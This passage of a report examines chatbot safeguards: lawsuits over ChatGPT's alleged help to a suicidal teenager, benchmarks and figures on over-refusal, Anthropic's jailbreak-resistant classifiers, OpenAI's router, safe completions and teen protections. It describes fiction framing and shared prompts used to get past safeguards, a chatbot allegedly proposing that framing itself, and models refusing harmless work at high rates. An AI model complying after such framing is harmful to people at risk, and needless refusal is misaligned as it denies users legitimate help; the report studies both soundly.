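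State governments have brought a different kind of case. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and began its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) by disputing the company's account of its parental controls. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, these states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

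That allegation matters differently here than in the Raine case, where the family has to connect a failed safeguard to a particular injury and OpenAI can reply that the user defeated it. A state accusing the company of misleading the public can use an easily defeated safeguard as evidence that the safety claims were false, whoever defeated it. One teenager's breach of the terms is a weak defense if millions of parents relied on those claims.

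Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Outlook India. The outlet also relays an Associated Press report that the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

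### Is a well-known workaround foreseeable?

The Raines claim in a single sentence that Adam was using GPT-4o in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". To extend that claim to the fictional framing, they need four premises:

1. Presenting a risky request as fiction was already a well-known way past the safeguards.
2. A company can reasonably foresee a well-known kind of use.
3. It must make its product reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, including forbidden ones.
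4. Banning a use in the terms does not transfer responsibility for it to the user.

There is strong evidence that the workaround was well known. People had been sharing role-play prompts since ChatGPT's first months, and OpenAI forbade users from circumventing its safeguards, so it probably expected some to try. If the family's transcript is accurate, the chatbot itself brought up the fictional purpose. OpenAI calls the use "unforeseeable", but that would be hard to defend if it means nobody at the company had imagined such a request.

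OpenAI has a better argument that it could not foresee what a particular person would do. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Predicting that some users will lie about their purpose is much easier than knowing which ones are lying. Product design usually involves the first kind of prediction, as when a carmaker expects crashes without knowing who will crash.

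Even so, a foreseeable use doesn't automatically make a design defective. Under one of the two California tests the Raines cite, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. They argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse suicide questions as firmly as it already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a question about suicide may come from a nurse with good reason to ask, while a long passage from a novel is copyrighted whoever requests it. But the family could make the more modest argument that ChatGPT could have kept answering novelists and stopped accepting a fictional purpose from someone who had already disclosed suicidal thoughts.

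OpenAI's terms give users notice of its rules, and the company can reasonably argue that people who deliberately break one bear some responsibility. A California jury can divide fault between Adam and OpenAI and reduce the damages by his share. The phrase "in whole or in part" leaves room for such a division.

The family can reply that Adam was 16 and in crisis, so he was poorly placed to obey a ban on seeking advice about self-harm. They can also argue that the ban shows OpenAI expected the behaviour. In addition, his parents are claiming for their own loss. In cases such as the Florida shooting, the person who was killed may never have used ChatGPT, in which case they couldn't have broken its terms. The usage policies that took effect on 29 October 2025 came too late to govern Adam's use, so the court will have to look at OpenAI's earlier terms.

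The Raines also fault OpenAI for failing to warn how easily users could get past its safeguards. With such a warning, they might have supervised their son more closely. A general warning would not need to explain any workaround, though it could still encourage a few people to look for one.

The family alleges that Adam died three weeks after the exchange about a character, following a conversation in which he told ChatGPT what he was preparing. Even if a court fully accepted the misuse argument, OpenAI would still need to answer for ChatGPT's replies after that disclosure, or show that they didn't contribute to his death.

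### What cases can tell other users

A full transcript can show that a chatbot withheld an answer, that the user changed the stated purpose, and that the chatbot then complied, but not how common this is. The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched Adam's devices after he died. Families who never search don't sue, and neither do people who got a dangerous answer but came to no harm. People helped by a referral also have no reason to go to court.

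The cases also provide little evidence about publicly shared advice. The Raines attribute the fictional framing to ChatGPT, not to a forum or video, and nothing in the conversation they quote suggests that Adam copied it. Even a transcript containing a known jailbreak prompt wouldn't show where the user found it, unless the user mentioned the source or investigators had the user's browsing history.

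Causation is harder to establish. Adam's attempts followed conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI says he had been having suicidal thoughts for years. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor", which doesn't require them to prove it was the only cause. A transcript can support that claim by showing that he repeated or acted on an answer, but it can't show what he would have done without that answer.

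### What the new laws require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to Adam's case. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike, continuing conversation, so whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT is debatable. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish its details. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.

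New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. Neither law has a rule on circumvention or settles whether breaking a company's terms weakens a user's claim.

The duty to refer users who express suicidal thoughts may not cover disguised requests, since someone who says a question is about a character may not have expressed any such thoughts. California's requirement to prevent harmful content is broader because it doesn't depend on what the user admits, but a protocol may still fail when a user lies about their purpose.

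From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, detection has improved, or the system is flagging more people who are only writing fiction. It will also leave out users at risk who hid their purpose well enough to avoid detection.

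## Measurements of over-blocking: what stricter filters cost ordinary users

The lawsuits concern answers that a chatbot allegedly should have withheld. Hardly anyone sues over a needless refusal, so evidence of these refusals has to come from tests, companies' traffic figures and users' own accounts.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, put them to a model and calculate the share it refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, all written by hand. Some use a word with two meanings, some ask about violence in video games, and some ask for a definition ("What is suicide?"). Another 200 questions are unsafe but differ from the safe ones by only a few words. They identify any model that scores well on the safe questions by answering everything.

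The researchers read every response and counted partial refusals separately from full ones. In a typical partial refusal, a model declined to help someone kill time at an airport, then suggested ways to pass the time there. With its original system prompt, Meta's open model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none, but answered even the most unsafe questions. Röttger and colleagues blame the needless refusals on oversensitivity to particular words.

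*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse harmless requests, using 80,000 questions that a language model wrote. The model produced harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The set includes about 1,000 hard questions that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But newer models usually refused fewer harmless questions than their predecessors, so developers can reduce over-refusal by making models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

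*OR-Bench* provides little evidence of how often models refuse real novelists, a gap that matters because fiction is also used as a workaround. The model that rewrote harmful requests for the benchmark kept turning them into fiction, so Cui and colleagues sensibly instructed it not to.

Researchers still use both sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common way to calculate the over-refusal rate. Another language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal.

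XSTest has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on it in August 2026. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its 250 questions, or about one to seven questions each. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%.

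Measured over-blocking also depends on whether a test counts only the model's refusals or includes blocks by the filters around it. On the hard *OR-Bench* questions, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of Jordan's requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would have missed nearly three-quarters of the unanswered questions.

Specialists can face far higher refusal rates. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions about biological research 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 questions, asked five times each. Still, Opus 4.7 refused all the other questions in the set, so it barely distinguished the benign ones from the rest.

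By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign messages about suicide and self-harm. Both results can be right, because they cover different models, subjects and questions. A chatbot's over-refusal rate depends on what it is asked, so one with a low average may still refuse a biologist's harmless questions nine times out of ten.

### The price of Anthropic's weapons filters

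Measuring how often a filter interrupts ordinary conversations requires real traffic instead of test questions, and only the companies have that traffic. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for filters it calls constitutional classifiers.

The "constitution" is a list of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier that checks the user's message and another that checks the answer as the chatbot produces it.

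*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main threat as a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. The researchers invited 405 people to look for one in a protected prototype and offered up to $15,000 per report. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so it was unusable as a product.

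An improved version cut this to about 1.74%, partly because the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

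Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then changed the design in three steps, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. First, they replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, because some disguised answers look harmless alone. Second, to save computation, they put a lighter classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the heavier one. Finally, they made the first check a probe, a simple calculation on the chatbot's internal activity that requires almost no extra computation.

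| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing cost | Result against attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | about 44% | not given | no universal jailbreak found |
| Improved version (Sharma and colleagues) | about 1.74% | not given | attackers did not target it |
| Chemical weapons only (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% of the chatbot's running cost | 95% of automated attacks blocked |
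| Older design, retested (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.073% | 100 (reference) | 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts |
| Question and answer read together (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version with probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

In the last four rows, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and the figures for computing use are relative to the older design.

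Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by about 87%. Much of that drop came from resetting thresholds. The older design refused only 0.073% of traffic once recalibrated, so the final version refuses about a third less. The two intermediate designs refused even less. The saving in computation is much larger, at more than 96%. The gain in security is harder to judge, because there was only one serious failure in 198,000 attempts and a second would have doubled the rate.

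The final figure is the share of real conversations that the classifiers would have refused in a December 2025 trial, which scored them in the background. As with the benchmarks, the average doesn't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of traffic closest to the forbidden subjects, the refusal rate there would be 5%.

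These figures all concern weapons, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, and the question uses words that rarely come up elsewhere. Messages about distress are much harder to separate from harmless ones, because someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may be describing suicidal thoughts, a failing marriage or marathon training.

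Distress is also more common. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, the same share of traffic that Anthropic's final version refused. A distress filter that flagged no more than that would have to make no mistakes to catch all of those messages. Anthropic's results show that a strict filter on a narrow subject can cause little over-blocking, but they don't show that the same is possible for suicide or eating disorders.

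### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, soon after OpenAI announced a router that switches between models, users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. The Decoder reported that one user documented the switch and others got similar results. A technical review by a user called Lex found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. A second model appeared to receive messages that might be asking for something illegal.

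In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded by confirming that OpenAI had started testing the router. He said it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a far broader category than the acute distress OpenAI had cited when it announced the router. He also said that the system judged each message separately and that any switch to another model was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but it didn't notify users of a switch, so only those who already suspected one would know to ask.

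Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that many paying adults were furious that they could not turn the router off, and compared their complaint to being made to watch television with the parental controls locked on. The subscriber who started the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* described conversations that stayed on the stricter model whatever the topic. That contradicts Turley's account of temporary switching, though the subscriber suspected a bug.

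The petition *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT* opened on 27 September. It asked for notice whenever a switch happened and for an opt-out or "Adult Mode", and stated that its supporters did not want OpenAI to remove safeguards altogether. By May 2026 it had about 3,850 signatures, or about five for every million of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had when the petition began.

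Users were angry again when OpenAI held a public question session on Reddit about a later model, GPT-5.1. Within hours, the post had more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes, according to The Decoder. Users reported that venting about work, fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons and mild romantic language had triggered the router. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and that the changes made it harder to use. OpenAI staff answered few questions but acknowledged that they had "a lot of feedback to work on".

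These reactions are good evidence that the router annoyed a vocal group, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it made mistakes. People who never noticed a switch had nothing to post about, and someone in crisis who got a better answer probably wouldn't praise the router on Reddit. The Decoder cautions that the people in that forum are unusually engaged, whereas most ChatGPT users never choose a model. To calculate an error rate, clinicians would need to judge a random sample of routed and unrouted messages, which outsiders can't draw.

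The complaints are also hard to separate from affection for GPT-4o, which OpenAI was replacing. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the Keep4o movement, a campaign to save the model, by theme. One theme was interventions such as routing, but the largest, with about 30% of posts, was people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), paying customers treat the choice of model as a right. Customers with that view would object to being switched to a stricter model even if it gave a better answer.

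### People who meet a scripted refusal

*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health, most often Pi, from the company Inflection. Most reported benefits, but a majority also said the safeguards had disrupted the support. Li, aged 18, said a refusal felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". Anna, who was depressed, told the chatbot that she had already called a crisis line without getting help, but it kept referring her to professionals.

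Another participant, A.D., began to avoid subjects that might get his messages flagged. This may be the most worrying account, because safeguards depend on people showing their distress. If people learn from a false alarm to hide it, their next message may look harmless when it isn't. One interview can't show how often this happens. Siddals and colleagues report that participants asked for better safeguards rather than fewer.

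In more recent interviews with 21 adolescents who had recently injured themselves, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) also found that safety restrictions sometimes blocked conversations the adolescents wanted to have. Many were already reluctant to tell an adult because they feared stigma, according to the paper, *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users described a refusal as an abrupt withdrawal, when a chatbot that had seemed attentive became impersonal. A mental health professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

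*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this effect "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The term is useful, but the user experiences quoted in the paper match those that Siddals and colleagues collected, so the paper shouldn't count as further evidence.

A scripted refusal often offers little more than a helpline number. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. One respondent was frustrated at being told to call. A third of respondents had chosen a chatbot because they feared other people would judge them, so a referral sent them back to the human contact they were avoiding.

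Referrals can still help. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which helplines reduced immediate risk for the people who contacted them, and the 16 mental health experts they interviewed regarded human contact as essential. The survey probably overstates how well chatbots serve people in crisis. In it, 79% of respondents were satisfied, but it was open only to people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. Neither the survey nor the interviews tracked whether a refusal made people's condition worse over time.

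### Do false alarms drive people to workarounds?

Critics of strict filters often argue that over-blocking defeats its own purpose, because frustrated users learn workarounds or move to a less guarded model. Some evidence, mostly from role-play with chatbot characters, supports the claim that frustrated users learn workarounds.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young Character.AI users said filters blocked legitimate fantasy and creative play. *Technically Love* (2026) found that complaints on Reddit often followed what users saw as a tightening of the rules on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. Some users then asked the community how to get around the filters, and others shared techniques or praised people who had succeeded.

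Frustration leads some people to shared guidance. But many of these users wanted explicit material that Character.AI had deliberately restricted, partly because it had so many underage users. A filter that blocks this material is working as intended, and a more accurate one would frustrate the same people just as much. The posts can't show how many workarounds come from false alarms and how many from rules that users dislike.

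People seeking emotional support reacted more mildly to refusals. A.D. censored himself, and Anna argued with the chatbot. Both were trying to continue an ordinary conversation, not get a dangerous answer.

The evidence that over-blocking pushes people towards less guarded models is weaker still. The router petition's warning that adults would be "driven away" doesn't show how many left. People who leave also disappear from the company's data and often from the forums researchers read. A convincing study would follow similar users before and after a filter became stricter and track which products they used next. No published study appears to have done this, and it would be especially hard with people at risk.

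Over-blocking could still plausibly harm people at risk indirectly, though nobody has measured this effect. Novelists and role-players who keep running into false alarms have an innocent reason to publish workarounds, and people at risk can read the same posts. Fewer false alarms would then reduce demand for shared workarounds and perhaps the number in circulation. That would benefit people at risk even if over-blocking had never driven any of them to use one.

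### When a false alarm leads to a careful answer

False alarms may do less harm than the discussion so far suggests, because the harm depends on how the chatbot responds to them. A careful answer inconveniences a harmless user much less than a refusal does.

The two-stage filters rely on this. In Anthropic's final version, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, but the whole system would have refused only 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe flagged would have gone ahead. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time, and the user need never know about it.

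Some false alarms do change the chatbot's answer, and the form of that answer then affects how users see it. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!*, the form of a refusal shaped participants' impressions more than any other factor. Participants preferred partial compliance, which is close to a safe completion, but models at the time rarely offered it. Participants were reacting to single, pre-written exchanges while playing an assigned role, so their preferences may not hold for someone in real distress.

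The router is a useful test of the argument because it often replaced one answer with another instead of refusing, and people were still angry. They objected to the colder tone, the lack of notice and the loss of a model they had paid for. A visible notice would address one complaint without weakening the safeguard, but an opt-out would be riskier because a person in crisis could also use it. Repeated caution can also wear people down. A novelist working on a bleak book might barely notice one cautious reply but give up after fifty.

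Clare, a mental health chatbot described in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, is at the other extreme. Its safety system deliberately flags too much content, which human moderators then review. But when the system detects suicidal thoughts or severe distress, it refers the user to a hotline and blocks them from further use. A user flagged by mistake can lose access to the chatbot entirely, so the human review is very important.

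The standard benchmarks don't measure a switch to careful answers well. *XSTest* counts a response that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, and the usual *OR-Bench* scoring treats direct and indirect refusals alike. A developer could replace curt refusals with much more considerate ones and see no change in the score.

Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested that a chatbot could explain that it is holding back because it makes mistakes and could hurt the user. They also suggested a "listening mode", in which the person can keep writing after the chatbot stops replying in its usual voice. Either would probably feel less like a rejection than a hotline number alone, but no one has yet tested whether either would help someone in crisis.

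## Developers' own records: what they changed and what it achieved

Chatbot developers can compare real conversations from before and after a change, which outside researchers can't do. They also decide which results to publish, and have little reason to publicise a change that didn't work. Most of the public record concerns ChatGPT, because OpenAI has announced a long series of changes since the Raine family sued. Some block a single known prompt, while others restrict everyone the company believes to be under 18. Safeguards that depend less on the wording of a request are generally harder to get around by rewording, but they affect more harmless users.

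### Blocking a known prompt

In 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security startup, found that a slightly altered version of a widely shared instruction made ChatGPT generate graphic and sexualised images. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, the BBC contacted OpenAI, which said it had investigated and added protections against similar image requests.

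We can't tell how much the fix achieved, because no success rates from before and after it appear to be public. OpenAI said it had targeted similar requests, which is more ambitious than blocking one text. But people can alter a public instruction again, and the fix works only if the new versions resemble the ones OpenAI anticipated. After ChatGPT's November 2023 update, most shared jailbreak prompts stopped working, but a few still succeeded most of the time.

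A fix also protects only the product that receives it. Mindgard told Axios that this jailbreak worked on Grok too. Mindgard is a security company that benefits from publicity about weaknesses like this, although Axios reviewed the prompt.

The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, so a filter applied only to the request would have had little to detect. A filter applied to the finished image could have detected the problem.

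### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to text in August 2025, when it introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. Its earlier training had taught models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer. Answers that break the safety rules lose reward, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Among answers that follow the rules, more helpful ones receive more reward. A model can also receive reward for explaining what it won't provide and offering something safer.

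For the medicines question, a model trained this way doesn't have to determine whether the user is a nurse, a novelist or someone thinking about suicide. It can give all of them the same answer, which leaves out doses but explains that some common medicines are dangerous together and that a pharmacist can check a particular list. A person at risk gains much less by claiming to be a novelist, because the model wasn't leaving out doses based on who was asking.

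OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an earlier model that it had trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments on the training method. It reported that safe-completion training made answers safer, especially when a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and considerably more helpful. The remaining failures were also less severe. Severity matters as much as the failure rate, because if a model fails just as often but each failure does half the damage, the expected harm halves.

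These are a developer's own measurements, and the method was designed largely for biology and computer security. In those subjects, a general explanation is often safe even when a detailed procedure isn't. A farewell note can't be divided into safe and unsafe parts in this way, because the whole note is harmful. This may partly explain why Transluce still found models that urged a user to seek support and wrote the note anyway.

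Safe completions also make refusal rates a worse measure of safety. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism reported that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%, according to *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of evidence to a British public inquiry by the news aggregator Head Topics. If the testers counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, they would have marked down harmless partial answers too. Assuming that every answer from the other models was harmful, ChatGPT would be as safe as they were if at least 32 of the 52 answers it gave per hundred requests were harmless. That is possible, but someone would have to grade the answers to find out, because a refusal count doesn't measure how harmful they were.

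Leaving out detail mainly affects the people who need it. A novelist may hardly notice the omission, but a nurse still has to look the detail up, and she may not realise that a fluent, friendly answer is incomplete unless the chatbot tells her.

### Carrying earlier distress into a new conversation

A safe completion limits the harm any single answer can do. It doesn't help the model detect that a request for a sad short story comes from someone who wrote the day before that they wanted to die. Starting a new chat would normally hide that earlier message from the model, whether or not the person intended that.

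In May 2026, OpenAI announced two safety changes to ChatGPT. The first was training it to interpret requests in light of a user's earlier distress. The second was carrying signs of danger from one conversation to another in short notes called safety summaries, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them to personalise answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation might be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account.

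When a note is relevant, ChatGPT can calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. In terms of the refusal rule, a note raises the estimated risk for one person but not for others who send the same words.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Internal test | Reported improvement | Highest possible safe-response rate before the change |
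|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 72% |
| Harm to others, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The last column is calculated from the improvements OpenAI published, because the company didn't publish the underlying rates. A rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the highest possible starting rate would be lower still. So before the change, ChatGPT responded unsuitably in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

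The rate afterwards could be almost anything, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. The first would leave 70% of dangerous conversations badly handled, and the second 10%. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the rate would not describe ordinary use.

The company checked the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a bit low for notes that can change how a chatbot treats a person. It could mean that most notes contained a trivial slip, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest mark. Notes with the lowest mark could include serious mistakes, such as wrongly recording a suicide plan.

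OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. This is somewhat reassuring about over-blocking, but OpenAI did not give a false-positive rate. That would require reporting how often the system wrote a summary about someone who was not at risk, and how often that summary made a later answer worse. The people most likely to be affected are those who write about suffering for harmless reasons, such as a novelist working on a bleak chapter, and their experience would barely affect an average over everyday chats.

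The summaries are aimed at situations like the one in the Raine complaint, where the family says Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts eleven days before he claimed to be asking about a character. OpenAI says only that it keeps the summaries for "a limited time", so it is unclear whether one would still have been available after eleven days. There would also be no summary for someone who had never revealed any sign of risk. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it leaves out eating disorders, where outside testers have found the safeguards much weaker.

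### Estimating the user's age

OpenAI can also apply stricter rules to a whole group of users instead of looking for signs of distress. In January 2026 it said it would automatically give minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT, using a model that predicts a user's age. The prediction is based on how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they have given, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

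Like other classifiers, an age predictor can err in two directions, treating an adult as a teenager or a teenager as an adult. OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 safeguards when it was unsure of a user's age, deliberately accepting that more adults would be treated as teenagers so that fewer teenagers would be treated as adults. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* welcomes this choice.

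ChatGPT can move an account to the teen version even if the owner has entered an adult's date of birth. An adult moved by mistake can switch back by proving their age through Persona, an outside verification company. This is a minor nuisance for many people, but someone who uses ChatGPT to talk about abuse or addiction and has told nobody else may have good reason to stop if they must identify themselves to a second company.

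OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its age predictor is wrong. Even a small error rate would affect many people, because the company says it has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them were adults and the predictor misclassified 1% of those adults as teenagers, nine million adults would face restrictions meant for teenagers.

Errors also happen in the other direction. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. None switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT saved the stated ages to its memory.

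Testers probably don't use an account as a child would, so the age predictor's results may have reflected their adult habits. But it should still be able to use a stated age as evidence. A user who says they are 13 gains nothing and could lose features, so the statement is much more believable than a claim to have a harmless purpose. Anthropic already acts on such statements from Claude's users.

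OpenAI said on 30 October that it had strengthened the predictor, which now keeps checking new signals. The institute's test came before that announcement, so it doesn't show how well the current version works.

### What the teen version changes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users who appear to be between 13 and 17. The rules for this age group forbid romantic language and first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. This removes one of the most common ways of presenting a risky request as fiction, but it also blocks much harmless storytelling.

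Some of the protection depends on parents. If a parent and teenager agree to link their accounts, the parent can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and may receive an alert in certain dangerous situations. The August launch added alerts about eating disorders. The parent can also turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content, although OpenAI says this doesn't give the teenager an adult account. An OpenAI representative told The Journal that the company wanted the product to be safe even for teenagers whose parents don't use the controls.

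The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. For the part on crisis support, it wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget gives the results for those 201:

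| What ChatGPT did | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Told the user to involve an adult they trust | 87% | 94% |

The teen version gave a hotline number in about 20 fewer of the 201 cases and directed more users to a trusted adult. This may be deliberate, since a parent at home may help more than a number many young people won't call, but it is a poor choice for a teenager whose parents are the problem. The institute concluded that ChatGPT now missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made. The institute must have counted other kinds of referral too, since ChatGPT gave hotline numbers in fewer than a quarter of the cases.

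The teen version may not account for all of the change. OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, and anything else it altered between early August and the second round of tests would also show up in the comparison.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were good. It recognised that a teenager with an eating disorder was in physical danger and told them to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. It refused to give another teenager a minimum calorie count, and it kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay. The institute still rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

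### Whether the alerts reach parents

The parental alerts caused the sharpest disagreement. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget at the launch that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour.

To test this, the institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts. Testers then wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in sessions lasting up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. The institute received four alerts during the rest of its testing, all from accounts with longer histories, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Three were about suicide or self-harm and one was about an eating disorder.

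OpenAI replied that alerts can start only after a parent has been linked to a teenager's account for three hours. It said most of the testing might have finished before the controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate, and that a technical fault might also have delayed some messages. The institute answered that only some of its accounts were within those three hours, and it stood by its findings.

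If both statements are accurate, OpenAI's explanation applies to only some of the accounts that produced no alerts. To say how badly the alerts failed, we would need to know how many of those accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. An earlier test makes it less likely that timing was the only problem. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that in November 2025, Common Sense Media waited between 24 and more than 48 hours for alerts after explicit messages about suicide, and some never came. Those delays are far longer than both three hours and the one-hour goal.

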